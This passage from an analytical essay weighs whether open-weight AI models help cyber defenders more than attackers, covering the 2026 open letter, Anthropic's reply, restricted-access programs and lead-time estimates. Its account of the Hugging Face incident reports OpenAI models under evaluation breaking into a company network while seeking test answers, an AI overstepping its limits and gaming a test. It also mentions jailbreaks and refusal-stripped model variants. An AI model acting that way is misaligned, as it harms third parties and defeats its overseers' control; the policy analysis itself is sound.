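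Tse and colleagues combine the approaches described above. They recommend that developers compare a model with existing tools and closed models, and also simulate the worst that a well-resourced attacker could do with the weights. They want danger thresholds to be lower for open models than for closed ones, because more people can modify an open model and nobody can monitor it. The threshold depends partly on society's ability to absorb harm, so the same model could be acceptable in one year and not in another. Because risks can accumulate over successive releases that each look acceptable, they also ask developers to review periodically whether the overall trend should change the threshold.

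One part of the framework is hard to reconcile with that last request. How much testing a model needs depends on its distance from the closed frontier, and models well below the frontier get a simplified evaluation. If closed models keep improving, a future open model exactly as capable as GLM-5.3 will eventually qualify for simplified evaluation, even if utilities and small firms have become no harder to attack. The periodic review could catch this moving-baseline problem, but the framework doesn't specify a limit on the total or who would enforce one.

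GLM-5.3 also shows why the version a developer releases can be the wrong version to test. Wallace and colleagues did not expect their extra training to change gpt-oss dramatically, because OpenAI had already trained it extensively. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so another team with enough money and skill might have made some of the same improvements, though Z.ai knew its own model best and surely had advantages that outsiders lacked. A June assessment that tested GLM-5.2 only as released would have missed this potential for improvement.

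## The 2026 dispute over whether open weights help defenders more

In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had just released Kimi K3, which was free to download and rivaled the best American models. According to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), the aim was to prevent a crippling cyber incident and to keep America's lead in AI.

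Much of the American industry opposed restrictions in an open letter on July 24, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft coordinated the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). By August 3, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive published a reply on July 27.

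Most of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over the technology they use. On security, it argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Both arguments could be right even if the next open release carried a high marginal risk, because neither is about how much a release adds to what attackers can already do.

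### Comparable models for defenders

Spelled out in full, the access argument has five steps:

1. Attackers use advanced AI.
2. To detect, simulate and respond to their attacks, defenders need models of comparable ability.
3. Many defenders can't get such models, or can't use them freely, unless the weights are open.
4. Either open weights help defenders at least as much as attackers, or the attackers would have had comparable models anyway.
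5. The government should therefore not prohibit open weights.

The signatories state steps 1, 2 and 5 and say little about the other two. Step 2 needs a measure of relative access, the gap between the best model a given defender can use and the best one its attackers can use. But equal access doesn't mean equal benefit, because a ransomware gang can start using a new model at once, while a hospital still has to check that a patch won't break its equipment.

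The argument therefore depends mostly on step 4, whose two halves need different evidence. If attackers already have comparable models, publishing another gives them little, and there is no need to work out who benefits more. The signatories seem to have this situation in mind, since they describe a world in which attackers already use advanced AI. But an open model of similar strength to the best closed models would give something new to criminals who can't access those. The argument then needs the other half of step 4, that defenders gain at least as much. Nvidia came closer to claiming this when it launched an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance three days after the letter. One of its vice presidents said that open development "produces stronger defense", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

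The signatories also compare open weights to open-source software, where many people can find flaws and fix them. The comparison works well for flaws that a model finds in other software, because anyone who finds one can send the maintainers a patch. It works less well for flaws in the model itself. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like source code, and a fix doesn't reach the copies people have already downloaded. In *AI #179 Part 2*, from his newsletter thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that the signatories credit open weights with the safety benefits of open software, which open weights mostly lack.

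### Single points of failure

Evaluating the other security argument requires measuring correlated failure, meaning how many defenders lose their tools at the same time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to sort security alerts. If they all depend on one closed service that is down 1% of the time, an average of 10 hospitals are without it, but every outage affects all 1,000. If each hospital instead runs its own open model and is offline 3% of the time, the average rises to 30, but it is extremely unlikely that all of them will be offline at once. A policymaker should therefore prefer the closed service if the goal is to reduce the average number of hospitals offline, but the open models if it is to limit how many are offline on the worst day.

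Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* recounts a case from six weeks before the letter. On June 12, Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable. The White House then barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's model known for its hacking ability. Anthropic found the rule too complicated to apply and withdrew both models for everyone.

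This shows that a single government order can take away two leading models at once, but not how many defenders relied on them or whether any were breached as a result. No government can withdraw an open model in this way, so both defenders and criminals who use one would keep access to it.

Open models can fail together too. The hospitals in the example fail independently only if their problems are local, such as a broken server. If they all run the same model and somebody discovers text that makes it ignore an intrusion, every copy has the flaw, and each hospital has to install the fix itself. The argument is therefore a stronger case for using several unrelated models than for open weights, although open weights do make that variety cheaper.

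### What Anthropic's reply disputes

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the reply that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help. He agreed with the signatories about competition and customer control, but rejected the idea that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers", adding that the opposite seemed at least as likely.

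Amodei rejected a stronger claim than the signatories made. They did not say that defenders gain more, and they did not use the word "necessarily". But unless attackers already have comparable models, the access argument depends on something close to the claim he rejected, and the letter contains no evidence for it.

The larger of Amodei's two worries about AI is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. He says publishing weights is irrelevant to this worry, since the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for an army. The worry depends on how countries' best models compare, and that comparison doesn't show whether hackers or hospitals gain more from downloading a model.

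His secondary worry is that models could be misused in cyberattacks or biological attacks, or could fail to do what their developers intend. Openness matters here because nobody can monitor or withdraw an open model. If China's labs stopped publishing weights, the worry about misuse would shrink, but the worry about national power would remain. Of his proposals, tighter controls on selling chips to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, mainly address national power. Mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models addresses misuse.

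### Whether the biology example carries over

Amodei's example of how access might favor attackers comes from biology rather than hacking. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponize a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, while defense would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and distribute Covid vaccines. Both sides in this example have the same model, but only the attacker can get results from it quickly.

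The example carries over to hacking only if attackers can act quickly and cheaply once they have the model, and if defense stays slow even when defenders use the same model. Attackers can do this more easily in hacking than in biology, since software attacks need no laboratory. The speed of defense varies a lot. A company that runs its own website can find a flaw, write a patch and install it the same day, but a utility may have to wait months for a supplier to approve changes to old control equipment.

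Software makers can also look for flaws before they ship a product, whereas nobody can redesign the human body before a virus appears. A company with good backups can often restore its systems after an attack, but deaths in a pandemic are permanent. The example therefore gives some reason to worry about old industrial equipment and much less reason to worry about software that its maker can update centrally. Amodei says that testing before release should settle such questions, but testing a model can't show how many defenders will use it or how fast they can install a patch.

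### Hugging Face's investigation

The best evidence for the access argument came from an attack that became public a week before the letter. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

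Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened. It first tried leading commercial models, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack code. Their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials within its network.

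The case bears directly on relative access and the speed of response. For a while, a capable defender could not use the best closed models for legitimate work, and solved the problem with an open model. The case is also a small example of correlated failure, since switching to another closed provider did not help.

Hugging Face's experience is weaker evidence that open weights help defenders more than attackers. The company has AI engineers, powerful hardware and an unusual familiarity with open models, so its experience is a poor guide to how a town's water utility would fare. It also didn't compare GLM-5.2 with a closed model that wouldn't refuse the work, so the days it saved may have come from using AI at all rather than from the model's openness. Closed providers could remove part of the advantage by giving incident responders a version that doesn't refuse, but they would find it harder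 to match the benefit of keeping all the data in-house. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure, but said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Hugging Face didn't know at first whether the attacker had used a closed or an open model. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the intruders were its own models, which it was evaluating at the time. Hugging Face engineer Lewis Tunstall later explained in Swissinfo's *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* that the models were looking for the answers to the security tests they were taking. So the incident isn't a case of criminals using open weights, but it doesn't show that open models are safer either. Andrei Kucharavy, the security lead for Switzerland's open model Apertus, told Swissinfo it was no coincidence that the recent incidents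 involved closed labs, and blamed weak supervision of those labs. But labs like OpenAI also have the strongest hacking models and run large tests with them, so one would expect the first such accidents there however well open models behave.

### Refusals and what they prove

Critics of open weights can cite the same model. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits.

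SaferAI measured how often the model refuses requests, and refusals are one of the obstacles an attacker faces. Hugging Face benefited from the same lack of refusals that worried SaferAI. A count of refusals can't show whether attackers or defenders use the model more, how much more often attackers succeed with it, or whether they could have got the same help by jailbreaking a closed model.

The refusal rate also matters less for an open model, since users can train refusals away. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version without refusals, and Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term for such versions. AISI research described by Swissinfo found these modified models substantially more helpful for criminal activity than models with their safeguards intact. This finding is more informative than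 a refusal rate, though it still measures the quality of the help rather than the number of crimes.

Neither side can easily cite tests of ability without weakening its own case. In July the American and British AI institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model never ran code of its choice on the target, the most severe outcome, while the strongest closed models did so 20 times on average with their safeguards off. This suggests that open models were less dangerous than many people feared, but it also means that a defender who could use only Kimi K3 had a much weaker model than the best closed ones. A month later Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 trailed only two American models among those it had tested on the same benchmark, as Axios noted. If that is right, open models became both more useful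 to defenders and more dangerous.

The signatories' claim that defenders can adapt open models to their needs has better evidence. *CyberFactory* (2026) reports that further training on security work raised an open model's score on the CyberGym test from 29.6% to 58.1%. It also reports that GLM-5.2, given instructions for analyzing vulnerabilities but no retraining, solved 46.5% of the tasks in 15-minute runs, slightly more than the 43.3% it had solved in an hour without the instructions. Defenders could use both methods on their own code, but attackers could also use them on other people's, and the scores don't distinguish between the two uses.

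### How much time there is

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, defends open models on different grounds from the signatories, although Interconnects AI signed the letter. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written in April when Anthropic announced Mythos, he called it a blessing that open models reach a given ability 6 to 18 months after closed ones, because the delay gives people time to study the new ability and fix important software. But defenders who rely on open models have to wait just as long. A longer delay therefore strengthens Lambert's argument but weakens the access argument, which depends on a small gap between open and closed models. By the summer, AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months was mostly below his range.

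Lambert also roughly estimates that running a model the size of Mythos would take about 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost some $10,000 a day. He concludes that publishing such a model would strengthen the best attackers without giving a superweapon to every teenager with an internet connection. However, most small defenders couldn't afford to run it either. He admits that hacking could be where publishing a model becomes morally gray, and that he doesn't know how much defenders could fix with months of private access to Mythos.

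Mowshowitz expects open models with the abilities of Mythos within about a year. He sees only two realistic outcomes, fixing enough vulnerabilities in time or accepting the damage, and he expects some of both. He thinks nothing can make an advanced open model safe, because users can remove its restrictions. He favors letting selected researchers examine a model's internals without publishing the weights, to keep some of the benefits of openness. That would help safety researchers, but it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, which needed to run a model itself during an attack.

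Scott Alexander is neutral about open weights and doubts that they are sustainable in the long run. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that hacking is a poor reason to fight for an early ban, because governments will react after the first serious losses and long before a collapse. He accepts that this could mean billions of dollars in damage. His argument depends on losses growing gradually enough to serve as a warning, so it could fail if the first major attack were very large. A ban imposed after the first serious losses would also come too late for models already published, although it could stop the release of stronger ones.

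Alexander has some reason to call Anthropic's position ambiguous. Amodei praised open models that "don't have dangerous capabilities", but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If they do, mandatory testing could rule out the strongest open models even if no one bans open weights as a category. The company's message has also shifted. In July, Amodei wrote that testing should show whether open models add risk. By November, Anthropic's head of international, Guillaume Princen, had said that they carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

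The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the greater danger is the harm government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. Someone who gives enough weight to those values could oppose restrictions even if attackers gained more from open models, so evidence about hacking can't settle that disagreement. Cato's commentary also wrongly suggests that Claude attacked Hugging Face, when the attackers were OpenAI's models.

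### Commercial interests on both sides

Almost everyone in the dispute has money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, so it gains when people run more of them. Replit builds its services on other companies' models and benefits when those are cheaper. An executive there told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. Hugging Face hosts open models, signed the letter and is the source of the best evidence for the access argument. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones could reduce its profits as it prepares to go public. Limits on chips and distillation would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

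These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't predict every position. OpenAI signed even though it also mostly sells closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear government control over which models companies can offer. Weeks after OpenAI signed, its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Amodei opposed a ban that he said would have protected American AI companies from competition.

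### The data that would decide it

Whether access helps defenders more depends on how many people on each side use a model, how soon they start, and how many defenders are able to run it. Invented numbers show how these combine. Suppose 10,000 organizations face the following chances of a breach in a year:

| | Organization doesn't use the model | Organization uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers don't use the model | 4% | 2% |
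| Attackers use the model | 6% | 3% |

Suppose there are 400 breaches a year before the release, and all attackers use the model afterwards. Breaches rise to 600 if no organization uses it and fall to 300 if every organization does. The release reduces breaches only if more than two-thirds of organizations use the model. If only half the attackers use it, breaches stay at 400 when 40% of organizations use it.

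Delay makes this worse. If attackers start using the model at once and 80% of organizations start a year later, there are 200 extra breaches in the first year and 40 fewer than before in each later year, so it takes five more years to make up the loss. If only half of the organizations can ever run the model, breaches settle at 450 a year and never return to 400.

The result also depends on the baseline. If attackers already have an equally good model from elsewhere, breaches start at 600, and a release that cuts them to 450 is a clear improvement. The signatories write as if this were the case, while Amodei's doubts matter most if attackers don't yet have such a model.

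Little data exists on how much defenders use open-weight models. A survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, cited by Cybernews, found that nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. But cost seems to be a large part of the reason, and a bank that uses a cheap model to write code isn't necessarily using one for defense. A useful survey would ask security teams, including those at small organizations, whether they use open models to find flaws, sort alerts or investigate intrusions.

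Attackers' use is harder to count, because only the developers of closed models can see misuse and report it. Counts of reported misuse will therefore overstate the misuse of closed models relative to open ones. Even Hugging Face, which had a detailed log of the attack, couldn't tell which model had carried it out. Investigators could look for traces of particular models in seized computers and attack tools, though they would probably learn most about attackers careless enough to get caught.

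Researchers could measure speed by recording when a model's weights become public, when attackers first use it on real targets, and when defenders first patch flaws it found. The date by which most affected organizations have installed a patch is more informative than the date of the first installation, since a few fast companies can make the whole group look better prepared than it is.

The share of defenders who can run a model is the easiest of these to estimate. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill ten H100 chips, or five if compressed to half that size. Few small utilities own such hardware, while a criminal group needs only one working copy to attack all of them. The utilities could rent the hardware or buy protection from a security company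 that runs one model for thousands of customers. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler signed the letter. Whether their smallest customers get this protection may matter more than how many organizations download the weights.

Developers' own evaluations don't yet collect such data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates cyber risk partly by whether the model shifts the offense-defense balance compared with similar open-weight models. But its evidence on ability comes from capture-the-flag challenges that test only how well the model finds vulnerabilities on its own.

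## Restricted access and the value of a head start for defenders

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can decide who uses the model first. In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered a model with strong hacking skills to selected defenders and kept it from the general public. Here the offense-defense balance is treated as a race. The argument is that attackers will have a comparable model before long, so defenders should fix as many flaws as they can before then.

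The argument therefore measures the balance by lead time, the length of the defenders' head start. But lead time has no value in itself, because a developer that withheld its model from everyone would delay attackers just as long without getting any flaws fixed. The argument holds only if the model finds flaws that public models miss, the chosen defenders fix them, and the fixes reach the machines that run the software before attackers catch up.

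Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the scheme gives the most important defenders "an asymmetric advantage". In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, it predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

### How the two companies chose defenders

Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 partners, mostly organizations whose software many others depend on. The partners used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for vulnerabilities. In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. It estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also uses the model to search open-source projects, and six outside security firms check many of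 the results.

OpenAI relies more on identity checks. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program began in February, and on April 14 the company announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Only users in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyze compiled programs without their source code.

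OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the access levels differed by May. A user asks for a working attack on a published flaw to check that a repair works. With default access, GPT-5.5 refuses, but it writes the attack for a verified defender. If the defender then asks it to run the attack against a live website, it refuses, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it.

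OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. Defenders' head start therefore consisted mostly of fewer refusals, and an attacker who found a way around GPT-5.5's refusals would have had much of the same help. The gap in ability grew in June. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the full version solved 39.5% of the tasks in ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5.

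Daybreak is OpenAI's wider cyber defense program. Security companies that join can build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their products, so their customers benefit without using the model directly. Another part, Patch the Planet, pays expert researchers to check the models' findings and write fixes for open-source projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week, the security firm and its partners found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports across 19 projects.

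### From flaws found to fixes installed

Both companies can show that their models find many flaws. By May 22, Anthropic and its Glasswing partners had found more than ten thousand of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand the partners had fixed in total.

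The records for open-source software are more complete. The table combines figures from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) as of November 2 with figures from OpenAI's *Daybreak* program page as of early October.

| Stage | Anthropic's open-source search | Daybreak's open-source work |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 | 858 |
| Confirmed by outside firms | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | No figure |
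| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | No figure |
| Repairs written by the program | No figure | 263 |
| Fixes released or accepted by maintainers | 629 | 143 |
| Fixes installed by users | No figure | No figure |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported and had accepted fixes equal to about 17% of the issues on OpenAI's list. The two percentages aren't comparable, because OpenAI's experts wrote repairs before approaching maintainers and Anthropic's denominator leaves out findings it hadn't yet reported. Neither company publishes the number in the last row, which matters most to the argument. Anthropic notes that a released patch may not be widely installed.

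OpenAI reports much larger figures for Codex Security, its tool for scanning code. By June, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system had automatically counted over 500,000 as fixed. But the tool doesn't require GPT-5.5-Cyber, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of the findings attackers could have used. The figures show that AI can speed up repairs, but we can learn little from them about what restricted access added.

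Anthropic's average patch time may also mislead. It reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. At that speed, maintainers would patch almost all of them within four months, yet they had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. The average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slow cases. Anthropic said the count was low because many reports were recent, some patches go unannounced, and maintainers were overloaded, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

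Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined the records about five months into the project. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger behind it showed only 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. In 18 cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

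If the maintainers' ratings are right, fewer of the unpatched flaws are dangerous, so the low number of patches is less alarming, but the head start is also less valuable. The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objecting that Anthropic asks people to trust it without details and denying that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

If his last point is right and attackers' models find the same flaws, defenders get no head start. Mozilla's results are evidence against this, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Anthropic also cites a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos found in the video software FFmpeg, in a line that automated testing tools had run five million times. This is weaker evidence, because it shows an advantage over those tools but not necessarily over other language models. Anthropic accepts that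 public models can find many flaws, and claims an advantage mainly in finding the most sophisticated ones and in exploiting them. Defenders may therefore have almost no head start on ordinary flaws.

### How long the lead can last

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, gives the best public estimate of how long this head start lasts. It estimates that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI calls this gap preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

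AISI matched each open model with an earlier closed one on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, from work for a technical novice to work for an expert with ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. On this set, GLM-5.2 was four months behind the closed models and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network. One example, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released just under seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't the best closed model at the time. The range of 4 to 7 months is therefore the lag for the leading open model, and other open models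 can be further behind.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The simulated networks also lack defenders and security tools that respond to attacks. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. The gap looks even smaller to an attacker when cost is included. A full network run cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

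Defenders' head start lasts at most until an open model matches the restricted one, because after that they can't assume that attackers lack the capability. It can end sooner if a government has built its own model in secret, if somebody steals access, or if another company releases a similar model with poor safeguards. Some attackers will be slow to adopt a new open model, but defenders can't plan on that.

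A defender's head start begins on the day it gets access. A head start of four to seven months from the launch of Glasswing in early April ends between early August and early November. The 150 organizations that Anthropic announced in June, which included many of the power, water and healthcare operators, therefore had only two to five months left.

These dates depend on open models matching Mythos as quickly as they matched earlier models, and AISI warns that its results don't predict this. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps it had seen. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 suggested a longer lead, at least for the hardest work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the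 attack once in ten runs, while the American models averaged 28.5 steps. But if Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 are right, that lead had shrunk by August.

The Decoder suggests an explanation for Kimi K3's weakness that would strengthen the case for restricted access. An American official has accused Moonshot of training the model on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If Moonshot did so, Anthropic's safeguards would have kept most offensive hacking out of those outputs, and Kimi K3 could not have learned it from them. Restricting a model might then lengthen the lead as well as determine who benefits from it. The explanation is a guess based on a pattern of scores, and no one has tested it by training comparable models with and without such outputs.

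### What four to seven months can achieve

An invented rate of repair shows what the lead could be worth. Suppose defenders know about a set of flaws on the first day and fix them at a rate of 0.25 a month, which means that about 22% of the remaining flaws get fixed each month. After a lead time of L months, the share without a fix is:

share without a fix = e^(−0.25L)

Suppose also that users install only 60% of the fixes before attackers catch up. The share of flaws that attackers can still use is then:

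share still usable = 1 − 0.6 × (1 − e^(−0.25L))

| Lead time | Flaws without a fix | Flaws attackers can still use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 61% | 76% |
| 4 months | 37% | 62% |
| 7 months | 17% | 50% |

A seven-month lead deals with more than four-fifths of the problem if published fixes are counted, but half if installed fixes are counted. At a 60% installation rate, at least 40% of the problem remains however long the developer holds the model back.

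Suppose policymakers start from a four-month lead and can improve one thing. Three more months of lead time would cut the usable share from 62% to 50%, doubling the rate of repair would cut it to 48%, and getting users to install 90% of fixes would cut it to 43%. The last option helps most and requires no further restriction on who can use the model.

The number of flaws fixed may also be the wrong measure, because an intruder may need only one that remains. If a system starts with ten of these flaws and each is fixed independently, the chance that all ten are fixed is about 1% after four months and 15% after seven. A developer could accurately report that its head start removed nearly two-thirds of the flaws in four months, even though almost every such system still had at least one. This calculation overstates the danger when an intruder has to combine several flaws or get past other protections.

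Anthropic's records suggest that even a rate of 0.25 a month is optimistic for open-source projects. When Garrity checked the ledger around the start of September, it listed nearly 2,300 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By November 2, maintainers had had about two months or more to fix these, but the dashboard showed only 629 patches for all reports, including newer ones. Even if every patch fixed one of the older findings, maintainers had fixed 27% of them, while the formula predicts 39% after two months. That implies a rate of at most about 0.16 a month, which would leave 53% of flaws unfixed after four months. The true rate for real flaws may be higher, since some reports are false alarms and Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes.

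Companies can patch their own code much faster. Anthropic says its business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers. Opus 4.7 was publicly available, so those repairs didn't require privileged access.

### Objections to choosing the defenders

Jaya Baloo, security chief of the company Aisle, argues that restrictions slow defenders more than attackers. In the Help Net Security interview *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she concedes that access controls create friction, raise costs and can gain time, especially against people who lack expertise. But she says defenders need the same capabilities as attackers to judge how serious a flaw is, and are also short of staff and bound by budgets and purchasing rules. She compares the restrictions to American export controls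 on encryption in the 1990s, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders.

Baloo's objection is strong against a rule that withdraws a model from everyone. But a scheme such as Glasswing gives its members a model that attackers can't openly buy. For defenders outside the scheme, the strength of the objection depends on what they could otherwise have used. If the model would otherwise have been released publicly at once, they lose several months of access, but so do the attackers who would have used it against them. She says security teams lose much more than attackers do, but gives no figures for either loss.

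She also thinks restricted access widens the gap between large and small organizations, because large ones can compensate with staff and money. Anthropic's own numbers support the concern. By June it had admitted or announced about 200 partners, fewer than one in a thousand of the hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers it said would probably need the most advanced tools.

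The usual reply is that a few well-chosen partners can protect many others. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, a small clinic gets the repair without applying to Anthropic for access. OpenAI's partner program works in a similar way, and the company has promised $1 billion in subsidized access for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. This reply is good for software that updates itself but weaker for a clinic with custom software or badly configured equipment, because nobody with access to the model is looking at those systems.

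Unauthorized users can also gain access to a restricted model. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a private online group that got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. Its members reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, but they still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating. Defenders would have had no head start against the group if its members had been criminals.

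A developer can cut off a stolen account, but only after noticing the theft, and every new partner makes that harder. Suppose each partner has a 0.5% chance of leaking access in any month. The chance of at least one leak a month is then 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. Admitting more small organizations would address Baloo's complaint about fairness but somewhat shorten the lead time. OpenAI's arrangement, in which only security companies have direct access, reduces the risk of a leak but leaves customers dependent on those companies.

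### The June order against Fable 5

On June 12, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government restricted access to them on a different principle, nationality. Its export-control order banned foreign users, including those inside the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

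Anthropic understood the jailbreak behind the order to be little more than a request to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted shortly afterwards that the government had released neither the order nor its reasons. The most likely legal basis was a 2018 export-control law. Officials regularly use it to send private letters restricting chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but they had never applied it this broadly to an AI model.

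We have to infer the measure behind the order from its form. Export controls protect one state's advantage over others, and this one restricted access by nationality. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable, while a British hospital or a Canadian security researcher could not. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) points out that the ban covered citizens of allied countries. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that it had set up trusted-access partnerships with Canada, France, Germany, Japan and other allies. Its program sorts users by whether they can show they are defenders.

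Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organized an open letter against the order. SC Media reports that he and his co-signers sent it to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director on June 14. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it when Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) covered it two days later. The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* argues that programmers and security teams need AI to find and fix flaws faster than their adversaries, and that taking the best tools from defenders without good reason is dangerous. The signatories come from the United States and its allies, but their main argument applies to defenders of any nationality.

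They also judge the order by the government's own standard. They warn that Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones, and that China probably has private capabilities beyond what it has published. If so, the order did nothing to slow China's own models, and it weakened the defenders who have to face them, because it ended up taking both models from Americans as well. The order lasted 18 days, so a defender who relied entirely on the two models lost about 15% of a four-month lead. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected.

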